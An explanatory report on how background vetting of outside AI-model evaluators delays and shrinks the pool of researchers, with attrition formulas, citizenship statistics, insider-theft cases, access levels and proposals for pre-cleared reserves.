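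AISI's staff work for the British government, so they must pass at least its baseline checks. METR, a private nonprofit, tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. The US government was apparently deciding which country's officials should go first, so a faster background check on AISI's researchers would have made no difference. The companies did not respond when Kelly asked them to confirm the request.

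Companies' own choices also matter more than vetting in several cases. Apollo's staff are already inside OpenAI, but NPR reported that they can't have a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list without first involving OpenAI. OpenAI says they can ask to speak to other employees. The company may have good reasons to protect its secrets, but to give Apollo's staff more freedom it would have to change its access rules rather than its vetting.

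Apollo and AISI had a week or less to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, and instant vetting would not have given them longer. Charnock and colleagues explain that companies might resist longer tests because they take up staff time and may delay a release. They also point out that companies may have few people who know how to set up secure access for outsiders. If so, a researcher could pass vetting and still have to wait for an account.

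Legal terms can discourage researchers who would pass any check. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement and gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's post. Some academics might refuse such terms because they need to publish freely.

Vetting matters most for people a company doesn't already know, but the best-documented cases involve organisations it already knew. A researcher who was never invited because she could not have passed vetting in time won't appear in a list of evaluations or a news report about access. Public evidence therefore probably understates the harm vetting does to newcomers, though it doesn't show by how much.

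An AI company may therefore need to speed up its contracts before faster background checks can help. Suppose it plans a four-week test and, on the first day, starts a contract negotiation that takes 20 days and a background check that takes 15. If it switched to a standard contract that took two days, the check would take longer than the contract, so cutting the check to five days would give the researcher ten more days with the model.

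## Estimating how many researchers a vetting rule would lose

Anyone proposing a vetting rule can make a rough forecast of how many suitable researchers it would leave:

Researchers remaining = N × e × a × exp(−λT)

N is the number of suitable people, meaning people who can do the work and would deserve approval if the vetting body knew everything about them. Refusing an unsuitable person therefore doesn't count as a loss. The variable e is the share of suitable people whom the rules allow to apply, and a is the share of those allowed who are willing to apply. T is the wait in months, and λ (lambda) is the monthly rate at which waiting applicants withdraw because of the vetting. Any spreadsheet can calculate exp, the exponential function.

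The formula assumes a constant withdrawal rate. If λ is 0.05, just under 5 percent of the people still waiting leave in any month, whether it is their first or their eighth. Out of 100 applicants, 95 remain after one month, 90 after two and 67 after eight. Real withdrawals are probably less regular, since applicants with other offers may leave early and others may leave together when a promised decision date passes.

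### A worked example

The inputs in this example are invented. Suppose 60 percent of 100 suitable researchers are eligible (e = 0.6), 80 percent of those are willing to apply (a = 0.8), and λ is 0.05. The eligibility rules exclude 40 people and another 12 decide not to apply, so 48 enter the process. About 32 remain after an eight-month wait, or about 46 after a one-month wait.

With the eight-month wait, the rule loses 68people, 52 of them before the wait begins and about 16 during it. The table shows how the results change when some inputs vary and the rest stay the same.

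| Change to the example | Researchers remaining |
|---|---|
| None (eight-month wait) | 32 |
| Wait falls to one month | 46 |
| Everyone is eligible | 54 |
| Everyone eligible applies | 40 |
| Withdrawal rate falls to 0.02 | 41 |
| Withdrawal rate doubles to 0.10 | 22 |
| Withdrawal rate doubles, wait falls to one month | 43 |
| Withdrawal rate doubles, everyone is eligible | 36 |
| Everyone is eligible, wait falls to one month | 76 |

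In this example, making everyone eligible recovers more people than shortening the wait, but which reform is better depends on λ, the monthly rate at which applicants withdraw. Making everyone eligible multiplies the result by 1.67 (1 divided by 0.6), while cutting seven months from the wait multiplies it by exp(7λ). The two are equal when λ is about 0.073. Above that rate, shortening the wait recovers more people, as it would here if applicants withdrew twice as fast.

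The inputs also affect one another. If news of a one-month wait raised the share willing to apply from 80 to 90 percent, 51 researchers would remain instead of 46. But people who become eligible under a looser rule may have foreign ties that slow their checks. If the 40 newly eligible people had to wait twelve months instead of eight, opening the process to everyone would leave 50 researchers instead of 54.

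The formula counts only losses, so it can't show whether an eligibility rule is worth having.

### How many AI researchers in the US are not citizens

Of the inputs, e has the best data, at least for a rule that admits only US citizens, as clearances do. The most direct figure comes from *Immigration Pathways and Plans of AI Talent* (Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2020), which reports a 2019 survey of recent graduates of leading AI doctoral programmes in the United States. Of the 211 who were working in the country, 76 (36 percent) were not citizens, which makes e 0.64, close to the invented value above.

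With a sample of that size, the true share could be anywhere from about 30 to 42 percent because of sampling error alone. The survey also left out researchers who earned their doctorates abroad and then moved to the United States. Few of them are likely to be citizens yet, so the share of non-citizens among all AI researchers in the country may well be higher.

More recent figures on degrees support the same conclusion. Temporary visa holders earned 61 percent of US doctorates in computer and information sciences in 2024, according to *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities*, an annual census by the government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES). The 61 percent excludes permanent residents, who can't hold a clearance either. The Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report* (2025) found that non-citizens earned 59 percent of AI-relevant doctorates in 2022,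 though its executive summary gives the share as "nearly half". The report defines AI-relevant broadly and includes chemical engineering because chip-making needs it.

Some of these graduates leave the country, so their share of degrees overstates their share of the workforce. Jauregui-Volpe reported in *New Data Show U.S. Retains Significant Share of Foreign Science and Engineering* that 32,650 of the 44,450 temporary visa holders who earned science and engineering doctorates between 2017 and 2019 were still in the United States in 2023. If the 2024 computer science graduates on temporary visas stay at the same rate (73 percent), and all their classmates stay, about 53 percent of those left in the country will have graduated on temporary visas. Few of that 53 percent will have become citizens within five years, so e for recent graduates could be below 0.5.

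Figures on birthplace are easy to misuse because many immigrants become citizens. AAU, an association of research universities, reports that 57 percent of doctoral-level computer and mathematical scientists working in the United States in 2023 were born abroad. But according to the National Science Board's *Science & Engineering Indicators* (2026), 54 percent of foreign-born science and technology workers from the 30 main countries of origin are US citizens, although 59 percent of those from India are not.

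Multiplying these figures suggests that between 26 percent (0.57 × 0.46) and 34 percent (0.57 × 0.59) of the computer and mathematical scientists are non-citizens. This is only a rough check, because the board's figures include many technical jobs that don't need a degree. The estimate is lower than the share in the degree figures, probably because it includes older scientists who have had time to naturalise.

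Where someone went to university is an even worse guide to eligibility. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) used a sample of authors from the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Among those at US institutions, only 31 percent had earned their first degree in the United States and 27 percent in China. Treating the other 69 percent as ineligible would exclude Americans who studied abroad and everyone who has since become a citizen.

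Counting work visas can instead give too low a number. At the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, He and Eckhardt estimate that holders of the H-1B visa for skilled workers make up 4.3 percent of the US AI workforce. This figure leaves out permanent residents and people on other visas, and it covers all AI jobs, not just research.

For a citizens-only rule applied to researchers in the United States, an e of 0.5 to 0.7 seems reasonable, with the lower end applying to people who recently finished a doctorate. Under the same rule, e would be close to zero for a team based in London or Toronto. A company without a citizenship rule could have an e close to 1, though sanctions law and conflicts of interest would still exclude some people.

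### The inputs without good data

National workforce figures are little help in choosing N. The estimates that He and Eckhardt found for AI jobs in the United States range from 50,000 to 200,000, but very few of those workers could test a model for biological risks, for example. A company would do better to list everyone it knows who could run the particular test, then ask two or three of them whom it has missed.

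Training also cannot quickly replace the people a rule loses. The Institute for Progress's *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (2025) reports that employment of computer research scientists grew by 73 percent between 2015 and 2019 while their average pay rose by 27 percent, which suggests that demand grew faster than supply.

No one seems to have published a usable value for a or λ. *Insights and Tools to Improve the Applicant Experience* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026) concluded that confusing official guidance can discourage qualified people. It drew on earlier research, interviews with vetting experts and industry meetings, but did not estimate how many people the guidance puts off. A recruiter told ASIS International that "a lot of" applicants leave during the wait, which could mean 10 percent or 60. Until better data exist, running the calculation with λ at both 0.02 and 0.10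 is safer than relying on a single guess.

### When the test has a fixed date

The formula counts everyone who eventually passes vetting, however late, so it overstates how many researchers can join a test that starts on a fixed date.

Suppose the 48 applicants from the example submit their forms one month before a test. Seventy percent of the checks take half a month and the rest take two months. The average wait is just under one month, so the formula predicts that about 46 people will remain. But only 33 can start on the first day (48 × 0.7, less one withdrawal), about as many as remained after the eight-month wait. Another 13 will pass a month later, when a four-week test is over.

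When the date is fixed, the company therefore needs to know what share of its checks finish within the notice it gives. A lower average wait won't help if it comes from speeding up checks that would have finished in time anyway.

### What a delay costs

The easiest cost to measure is pay for people who can't yet do their jobs. An employer can multiply the number of people waiting by the months they wait and by what each costs per month, then subtract the value of any other work they do. Federal News Network puts the average annual cost of a contractor with a Top Secret clearance at $200,000. At that rate, an employee who sits idle for eight months costs about $133,000. According to LawAI, the fee an agency pays for a first Top Secret clearance starts at just over $5,000, so eight idle months can cost more than 25 times as much as the vetting.

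National totals of this kind are suspect. *Security Clearance Reciprocity*, a report by INSA, an association that represents intelligence contractors among others, estimated that slow transfers of clearances in the intelligence agencies waste 1,000 labour-years, worth $2 billion, each year. But 1,000 labour-years at $200,000 each would cost $200 million, a tenth of that sum. INSA also suggested that the loss across the whole government could approach 90,000 labour-years worth more than $8 billion, or about $90,000 each. INSA called its calculation rough, and the figures are too inconsistent to use.

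Gordon (1985), in *Security Clearance Delays Cost Defense Dept. $1 Billion a Year*, reported testimony to a Senate subcommittee that staff left idle by clearance delays cost the Pentagon almost $1 billion a year.

Outside researchers usually keep their jobs while they wait for vetting, so an AI company may spend little or nothing on pay for idle time. Its main loss is the tests they don't run. A company can count the tests it cancelled or cut short and the person-days it lost. Multiplying those days by a daily rate gives what the company would have paid for the work, but this far understates the loss if a week of testing would have uncovered a dangerous fault.

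The largest cost may come from finding a problem after release instead of before. A company can estimate this cost by multiplying the chance that a missed test would have found a serious fault, the chance that nobody else would have found the fault before release, and the extra cost of dealing with it afterwards. With invented values of 10 percent, 50 percent and $2 million, the expected cost is $100,000 per missed test.

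A company could base the first number on how often its past tests led it to change a model. The second is harder to estimate, but the company could check how often two independent teams found the same fault. It can add up what it spends on repairs after a release, but it can't easily measure the harm to other people. If a model helps someone make a weapon, that harm could be far greater than everything else in the calculation. A decision-maker should report the harm to others separately instead of including a guess about it in a single total.

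### Where the estimate misleads

A headcount would not show whether the best-known researchers tend to leave first. Suppose 24 of the 48 applicants are well known and withdraw at 9 percent a month, while the other 24 withdraw at 1 percent a month. After eight months, 34 people remain, almost the same as in the original example, but half of the well-known researchers have left, compared with 8 percent of the others.

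Migration offers a real example of how much a headcount can leave out. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at US institutions in 2019 and found that only ten had since left for China. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, which has raised more than a billion dollars and makes some of the strongest open models. These researchers did not leave because of vetting, but calling their departure a 10 percent loss would clearly understate it.

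The formula also ignores how people depend on each other. If a test needs a biologist, a security engineer and an interpretability researcher (someone who studies a model's internal workings), and none has a substitute, losing any one of them stops the test. With λ at 0.05, each has a 67 percent chance of still being available after eight months, but the chance that all three are available is only 30 percent (0.67 cubed), compared with 86 percent after one month. In such cases, shortening the wait helps much more than one would expect from the number of researchers it retains.

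The formula can also overstate the loss, because some people who withdraw may come back later. In the survey by Aiken and colleagues, 95 percent of the AI graduates who had left the United States said they were at least somewhat likely to move back at some point. This figure reflects the stated intentions of only about 40 people, and it concerns emigration rather than withdrawal from vetting, but it is a reason not to treat every departure as permanent. If four of the 16 people who withdrew in the worked example came back within a year, the lasting loss would be 12, though those four might have to start the check again.

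### Records to keep

A company can replace most of the guesses with its own data if it starts keeping records before it introduces a rule.

| Input | What to record |
|---|---|
| N | Everyone who could do the work, listed before anyone considers eligibility |
| e | How many people each rule excludes, including those the company never invited |
| a | Invitations sent, forms started and forms submitted, with reasons for declining |
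| λ | The date, stage and reason for each withdrawal, and whether the person would have stayed for a faster decision |
| T | Dates for each stage, including for people who withdraw |
| Cost | Paid idle days, tests cancelled or shortened, and faults found after release that a cancelled test would have covered |
| Returns | Whether people who withdrew later applied again |

Official statistics often omit withdrawals. For example, Australia's vetting agency reported 61,339 completed cases for 2020–21, but this total excludes cancellations (AGSVA, 2021), so readers can't tell from it how many applicants gave up.

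Everyone must also measure waiting times from the same point. Before Britain merged its two main vetting services, one measured from when it received an application, even an incomplete one, while the other measured from when the applicant had supplied everything correctly, according to the National Audit Office. Their waiting times were therefore not comparable, and the merged service could not produce complete records for its first 15 months.

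Applicants can help keep the records accurate. Walsh and colleagues recommend tools that let applicants follow their progress, and ways to give feedback. A tracker that shows each stage also gives the company a dated history. A "withdraw" button with a short question about the reason would record withdrawals by people who might otherwise just stop replying.

To estimate λ from these records, a company divides the number of withdrawals by the total months applicants spent waiting. If 30 applicants wait 45 months in total and three withdraw because of the vetting, λ is 3 divided by 45, or about 0.07 per month. With only three withdrawals, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.014 to 0.19. That uncertainty hardly matters for a one-month check, because between 82 and 99 percent of applicants would remain. For an eight-month check, the range would be about 21 to 90 percent, so the company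 would need far more data before it could trust the forecast.

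## Deciding how much vetting each kind of access needs

A vetting rule that loses a third of the suitable researchers could still be worthwhile if it prevented a serious theft. Whether the rule is worthwhile depends on what a dishonest researcher could take, and on whether a background check would prevent the theft more effectively than a technical limit that delays nobody.

### The case for vetting

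Supporters of strict vetting point out that some losses are permanent. A company can sue a researcher who breaks a non-disclosure agreement, and prosecutors can charge her, but neither can make a competitor forget a trade secret. If she copies a model's weights, whoever receives them can run the model without safeguards for as long as they keep the files.

Charnock and colleagues describe how deep access could lead to such harm. A malicious evaluator could use a "helpful-only" model, which hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, to help with a cyberattack. Someone who can see a model's activations and gradients (the signals that guide changes to the weights during training) might reconstruct some of its parameters, or even the weights. They consider leaks by outside evaluators unlikely, but a single leak could seriously harm a company.

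Even a normally honest researcher may break her contract under pressure. She may have heavy debts, or relatives in a country whose security service can threaten them, and the prospect of a lawsuit does little to deter her if she fears something worse. This is one reason US adjudicators look at finances and foreign influence. Vetting may also deter people who expect a background check to expose them.

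### Would a check have caught known thieves?

The best-documented theft of AI secrets is that by Linwei Ding, a software engineer whom Google hired in 2019. According to the Justice Department's indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), he began uploading confidential files to a personal account in May 2022 and uploaded more than 500 over the next year. Around June 2022, a young Chinese technology company offered to make him its chief technology officer. He later founded his own company in China. He did not tell Google about the offer or his company.

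A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage (Justice Department, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). In August the judge upheld the theft counts but threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

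A background check on Ding in 2019 would probably have missed the thefts and company ties described in the indictment, because they began three years later. A rule against hiring Chinese nationals would have excluded him, along with a large share of the field. A repeat check might have done better, since he was running a company by May 2023 and presented it to investors in Beijing that November.

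But Ding's case is also evidence against relying on technical limits instead of vetting. Google logged file transfers, monitored data leaving its network and restricted sensitive files to staff who needed them. Ding avoided immediate detection by copying text into a notes application on his work laptop and turning the notes into PDFs. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at the office door so that he seemed to be at work. Google found the early uploads only in late December 2023, 19 months after they began, when it learned of the Beijing presentation and searched his network history.

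In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, alleging that he had admitted in writing to stealing secrets about its Grok model to take to its American rival OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). He had sold about $7 million of xAI stock three days before he resigned. A judge dismissed xAI's separate suit against OpenAI because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything or that its engineers knew he might have, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). That ruling concerned OpenAI's conduct, not Li's. If xAI's account is right, checks for debts, crimes and foreign ties would not have addressed the risk Li posed.

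File-transfer logs also can't detect someone photographing a screen. In a case about computer processors rather than AI models, the Justice Department alleged that a couple photographed hundreds of screens of confidential information from Google and another company over several months. The night before they flew to Iran in December 2023, one of them allegedly took about 24 photographs of the other's work screen. This would be much harder in a supervised room where phones are banned, but easy for a researcher working from home.

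These cases suggest that a check at hiring is a poor way to catch someone who turns to theft years later. They can't show how many thefts vetting prevents, because people who were refused or were afraid to apply never became insiders. The cases also involve employees, whereas an outside researcher with a one-week account has less time to steal and was checked only weeks earlier. But she usually has another employer, so a company should look closely at who pays her and who will see her work.

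### What refusal rates can show

Refusals are rare. The rate of favourable outcomes reported to NISPPAC was 98 percent, so at most about 2 percent were refusals. AI companies do not seem to publish refusal rates for outside researchers.

The 2 percent refusal rate is compatible with very different results, so it doesn't show that vetting achieves little. Suppose two of 1,000 applicants intend to steal, and the vetting body refuses 20 people. If one of those 20 is a would-be thief, vetting has halved the number of thieves admitted. If all 20 were refused for old debts and both would-be thieves have clean records, vetting has stopped neither. If another eight would-be thieves didn't apply because they feared the check, the main benefit of vetting is deterrence.

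Deterrence is hard to measure by other means. A company could count how many people drop out when it tells them what it will check, but honest researchers who dislike intrusive questions would drop out too. Comparing thefts at companies with strict and light vetting would be more direct, but few thefts are known, and a company with better monitoring will find more of them, which could make its vetting look worse.

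### What goes wrong when vetting is hurried or ignored

Vetting protects less when the people doing it skip steps to save time. The largest known example is USIS, the contractor whose departure helped create the US backlog. The Justice Department alleged that between March 2008 and September 2012, USIS sent investigations to OPM as complete even though some of the reports had not had the quality review its contract required.

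The government alleged that USIS had skipped reviews of its investigations. The allegation covered more than 665,000 investigations, almost 40 percent of the company's total for the period, according to JURIST's *DOJ brings fraud charges on background check firm that cleared Snowden* (2014). JURIST wrote that USIS had "faked" the checks, but the government did not allege that the investigations were invented.

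The government said USIS did this to raise its revenue and profits. Officials also said staff released cases to meet internal goals, according to The Hill's *Background check company that screened Snowden to forfeit $30M*. Blake Percival, a former executive, brought the lawsuit as a whistleblower, and the government joined it, according to the Justice Department's *US Government Intervenes in False Claims Lawsuit Against United States Investigations Services*.

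USIS and its parent company settled in 2015 by giving up at least $30 million that they claimed OPM owed them, or about $45 for each investigation at issue. No court decided whether they were liable. USIS had screened Edward Snowden, who leaked secret documents about US surveillance, and Aaron Alexis, who carried out the 2013 shooting at the Washington Navy Yard. The settlement does not establish that a skipped review let either man through, and nobody seems to know how many unsuitable people did get through. An AI company that uses a screening firm can reduce the risk by re-examining a random sample of the firm's files and by not paying the firm solely for the number of cases it finishes.

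Pressure to hire can have the same effect inside an agency. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a 17-year veteran of Immigration and Customs Enforcement complained that the agency had reduced scrutiny of recruits to hire them faster. Other current and former employees made broadly similar complaints, though these are accusations rather than findings.

A careful decision is useless if nobody acts on it. In September 2026, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security published an audit of US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS). About 15,700 USCIS employees hold the more sensitive kinds of national security post. The auditors found 14 who still held such posts in April 2025 although officials had denied or revoked their clearance or eligibility, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Denial Was Final. The Removal Had No Owner* (2026). Ten had stayed for an average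 of about seven years after officials found them ineligible. One asylum officer was still in the same job three months after losing a final appeal. The auditors also found 18 employees who had no suitability decision on file after an average of two years at work.

Department officials said it was "simply incorrect" to suggest that the employees had held national security posts for years without appropriate vetting (Newhouse, 2026, *Dozens of federal immigration employees stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns*). USCIS argued that eight of the 14 cases began before new rules took effect in June 2017, and that until then it had little power to remove people whose jobs did not require a clearance. It also said it had barred the employees from classified information and sensitive duties. The inspector general replied that USCIS had no records showing it had given them other work.

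The objection may hold for some of the older cases, but not for that of the asylum officer, whose final refusal came in 2025. The auditors traced the problem to department policy, which doesn't assign anyone to decide what happens to an employee after the last appeal.

USCIS also said that it had removed or reassigned 48 people since the 2017 rules, and that another 52 had left during review or appeal. The auditors did not verify these numbers. If they are right, a count of removals would miss more than half of the people who left sensitive posts because of vetting or during it.

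At about 20 airports, the Transportation Security Administration failed to enforce its screening rules, and some workers kept active badges for months despite notices that disqualified them (Newhouse, 2026, *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds*). An AI company can avoid this by naming one person who must close a researcher's account after the researcher is refused access, and by making every account expire unless someone renews it.

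### Matching the check to the access

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels for outside evaluations, each combining a type of access to the model with an amount of information about it. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, and might suit a minor update or a low-risk model. AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, for a model significantly more capable than earlier ones. AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information, for a very large jump in capability or a release decision that depends on the results.

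The levels describe what a test needs, so a company still has to decide how to vet the people who run it. The waits in the table are suggested maximums for the whole vetting process, based on the checks a private company can carry out. They assume that the company uses the technical limits in the third column.

| Kind of access | What someone could take or misuse | Technical limits | What a personal check adds | Longest reasonable wait |
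|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box, safeguards on (AL1) | News of an unreleased model, examples of its output | Expiring account, usage caps, logs | Confirms identity and employer, finds sanctions | 2 days |
| Black-box, safeguards off (AL1) | Dangerous answers, help with an attack | The above, plus live monitoring of requests | Confirms experience and a legitimate purpose | 1 week |
| Grey-box (AL2) | Design details, harmful fine-tuned versions, weaknesses in filters | Remote interface, fine-tuned copies kept on company servers | Finds conflicts of interest and undisclosed funders | 2 weeks |
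| White-box through a remote interface (AL3) | Detailed internals, possibly parts of the weights | Weights kept on company servers, limits on data leaving them | Adds criminal records and a fuller work history | 3 weeks |
| Work on company premises | Documents, conversations, anything on a screen | Escorts, company devices, rooms without phones | Same as for white-box access | 3 weeks |
| A copy of the weights | The whole model, permanently | Few that work once the copy leaves the company | Everything the company can lawfully check | Months |

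When a researcher has black-box access, the company should mainly consider whether the model's safeguards are on. If they are, she can do little that she couldn't do with the public product a few weeks later, so a long check would add little protection. If they are off, a background check can't establish what she will ask the model. Someone reading her requests as she makes them is more likely to notice when a test of biological knowledge turns into a request for instructions.

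As Charnock and colleagues define it, grey-box access (AL2) lets an evaluator fine-tune a model on her own data as well as read some of its internal numbers. Only white-box access lets her change the training objective. A researcher with grey-box access could therefore produce a dangerous version of a model. If that version stays on the company's servers and the company deletes it after the test, she can't take it with her, whether or not she passed vetting.

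Companies can give a researcher white-box access through a remote interface without handing over the weights. More advanced methods, such as secure enclaves (protected computing environments that keep sensitive data hidden from the people using them), could give more protection. But according to Charnock and colleagues, these tools probably need to become more efficient before companies can rely on them at scale, and enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time. Until then, companies have to vet researchers to cover some of the remaining risk.

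Technical limits are weakest at protecting information that a researcher reads and remembers. At the fullest level of disclosure, she might see how the company selects its training data and which prompts defeat its safeguards. She could easily remember a successful attack on a filter, though not a large model's weights. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies redact details the evaluation doesn't need and give high-risk reports only to evaluators with strong security. A company can therefore vet two people with the same model access differently if only one of them will read its internal reports.

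A visitor working on company premises may overhear a conversation or see a colleague's screen. If she only needs to read documents for two days, an escort and a review room can replace most of the check. This arrangement is impractical for a four-month placement, so a three-week check is easier to justify.

This approach causes the most trouble at AL3. When a release decision depends on an outside test, the testers need the deepest access, and therefore the longest check, when the company has the least time to spare. Early vetting therefore matters most at this level.

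### A break-even test

A further check is worth having if the harm it is expected to prevent exceeds the value of the research it is expected to lose. For each researcher, the condition is:

q × d × H > L × V

Here q is the chance that she would cause serious harm without the added check, and d is the chance that the check would stop or deter her if she would otherwise cause that harm. H is the cost of the harm. L is the chance that the company loses her work because of the check, and V is what that work is worth. If the check is expensive to run, its price also belongs on the right-hand side.

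In this invented example, a three-week check has d at 20 percent, H at $50 million, L at 10 percent and V at $100,000. The expected loss of research is $10,000 per researcher (0.1 × $100,000). The check would prevent an expected $10 million of harm for each researcher who would otherwise cause it (0.2 × $50 million). It therefore breaks even when q is 0.001, or one researcher in 1,000. The table changes the assumptions one case at a time.

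| Assumptions | Value of q at which the check breaks even |
|---|---|
| As above | 1 in 1,000 |
| A remote interface cuts the harm to $2 million | 1 in 40 |
| The researcher holds a copy of the weights, and the harm is $5 billion | 1 in 100,000 |
| Her work is worth $1 million | 1 in 100 |
| An eight-month check loses a further third of researchers and stops a further 5 percent of thieves | 1 in 75 |

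The last row covers the extra benefit and loss from moving to the longer check. A company that compared an eight-month check with no check could credit the eight-month check with benefits that a three-week check would also have provided.

Nobody knows q. If one researcher in 100 would cause serious harm, the three-week check prevents an expected $100,000 of harm per researcher, ten times what it costs in lost research. If only one in 100,000 would, it prevents $100, a hundredth of the cost. We can't estimate q from the known insider cases, because we don't know how many people had similar access and did nothing wrong.

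A company's own clean record doesn't show that q is low either. If 200 outside researchers have had access and none has caused serious harm, q could still plausibly be as high as 1.5 percent. (When an event has not happened in n independent trials, the upper end of the 95 percent confidence range for its probability is roughly 3/n.) To be reasonably sure that q is below one in 1,000, the company would need about 3,000 researchers without an incident, which would take a century at 30 a year. It would also have to be confident of noticing any theft, and Google took 19 months to find Ding's early uploads.

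The value of the research, V, is also uncertain, and an analyst who counts disasters on only one side can get almost any answer. If H includes the harm from a stolen model that helps someone make a weapon, V should include the chance that a cancelled test would have revealed the same danger before release.

A company can still use the test without knowing q exactly, by judging whether the break-even value is believable. One in 40 seems far too high for established researchers working through a remote interface, so a three-week check is hard to defend for them. One in 100,000 is so low that strict vetting is easy to justify for anyone who will hold the weights. Near one in 1,000, people can reasonably disagree, and a company may do better to reduce H with tighter technical limits than to lengthen the check, since those limits also apply to people who would have passed it.

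## Shortening the wait without dropping the checks

After a company decides how thorough a check should be, it can still choose when to run the check, what the researcher does in the meantime, and whether to repeat vetting that someone else has done. The simplest change is to vet researchers before there is a test for them to join.

### Clearing people before anyone needs them

LawAI proposes a National AI Reserve Corps, a pool of experts who would keep their ordinary jobs until the government called them up for an AI emergency. The government would start their clearances as soon as it recruited them. A Top Secret clearance would take as long as it does now, but the experts would already have it when an emergency began.

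The proposal draws on interviews with current and former US officials, consultations with outside AI security experts, and public documents. Interviews are a reasonable way to learn how clearances go wrong, though several of LawAI's claims about clearances come from a single unnamed expert. LawAI considered only US citizens, so its reserve would not help the many researchers who can't hold a clearance.

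LawAI prefers a reserve to more permanent staff partly because the government could not afford to keep hundreds of specialists at competitive salaries. Reservists would also keep their skills current, because they would stay at the companies and laboratories working on the newest systems between emergencies. They would serve as "special government employees", a legal status for people who work for the government for up to 130 days a year. People with this status face somewhat looser conflict-of-interest rules, and an outside employer can keep paying them.

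The United States tried something similar with the National Defense Executive Reserve, a Cold War pool of volunteers, largely from industry, who were supposed to join the government in a national emergency. According to LawAI, the government never activated it. A 1983 report found low membership, inconsistent recruiting and training, very little money and too few specific assignments. The reserve has been defunct since the end of the Cold War.

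An AI reserve could decay in the same way even if its membership list stayed full. In a reserve of 100 people, if 80 still have a valid clearance, employers release 60 percent of those, and half of the people released have the skills the emergency requires, only 24 can help. Employers may well refuse, since a company caught up in an AI crisis would want its own experts working on it. Clearances can also lapse. A contractor who has gone more than 24 months without access to classified information needs a new clearance, and a similar rule could affect reservists who aren't called up. An unannounced drill to count how many members can start within two days would expose these problems. LawAI suggests joint exercises about twice a year, perhaps alongside AI conferences that many reservists would attend anyway.

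In June 2026 the government took up part of the idea. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the director of OPM 120 days, until October 3, to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of experts from outside government. The memorandum does not set the reserve's size or its members' pay, and it does not require OPM to clear members in advance. OPM could have met the deadline by starting to plan, and it is unclear whether anyone has joined.

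OPM must also coordinate with the Department of Homeland Security, which could hurt recruitment. Several researchers at leading AI companies told LawAI they would be less likely to work for a programme sponsored by that department, because of its bureaucracy and their objections to its work.

Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the reserve has no funding of its own and no basis in law that would survive a change of administration. It wants Congress to use the annual defence bill to create a reserve with clearances processed in advance. Mahmood (2026), in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, had already called for a part-time reserve for the US Tech Force, a federal programme that brings technologists into government.

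An AI company can do the same thing on a small scale without waiting for a law. If it expects to need 30 researchers in a year, it could vet 40 in January. At an assumed $500 per check, the ten extra checks would cost $5,000, likely far less than a cancelled test. The greater risk is that checks go out of date. A researcher who passed in January may have a new employer by September, so the company should ask about jobs and funders again before each test.

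### Starting with limited access

Some researchers will still arrive unvetted, and provisional access lets them start work while the check is under way. One interviewee told LawAI that the Defense Department had recently cut the time for an interim clearance to days or weeks. But some agencies restrict interim clearances so heavily that getting one quickly can be of little use.

Official statistics would not show whether researchers who start early are doing the work they were hired for. According to the Performance Accountability Council, 30 agencies now say they can report how long their preliminary determinations take, up from two in fiscal 2024. Those figures record when a person may start work, so someone who then spends four months reading unclassified manuals still counts as having started early.

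Before an outside researcher gets access to an unreleased model, she can do a lot of work that doesn't require a security check. She can write her test plan, build the test and debug it on the public version. If she studies a model's internal workings, she can try out her methods on an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download.

Once the company has confirmed a researcher's identity and employer and searched the sanctions lists, she can run tests on the unreleased model with its safeguards on. The company can give her more access as it finishes each remaining check, leaving internal reports and full access to the model's internals for last.

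The order of work can decide whether a short test is possible. Suppose a researcher has four weeks with a model, her security check takes three of them, and she needs ten days to prepare. The test will end before she is ready if she waits to pass the check before preparing, but if she prepares during the check, she can spend the whole last week on the experiments that need deep access.

If researchers have provisional access for weeks and produce nothing, the access is too narrow. Provisional access can also become permanent because nobody finishes the check. An account that expires after 30 days forces someone to make a decision. The company should also count how many people it refuses after they have started. If it keeps finding serious problems at that stage, its early checks are too weak or it grants too much access early on.

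### Accepting a check that someone else has done

The US government has long told its agencies to accept each other's vetting decisions, but transferring a clearance can still take weeks or months. According to LawAI, this can happen even when a person's clearance is higher than the new job requires, and contractors' clearances can be even harder to transfer.

The two-day figure for Defense Department transfers is close to the best case, because it covers only people who stay within the department and move to a post at the same or a lower level. The council plans to measure transfers across the rest of the executive branch once the government's new vetting system can supply the data.

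Missing records explain some of the difference. GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2024) reports that 28 of the 31 agencies surveyed said computer systems sometimes lacked the information they needed to accept an earlier decision. Contractors complained that agencies did not tell them when a transfer was running late, which makes it hard to plan or staff a project. GAO heard from 293 of the 600 contractors it approached. The problem is clearly common, but neither survey was designed to represent the whole government, so its true frequency is unknown.

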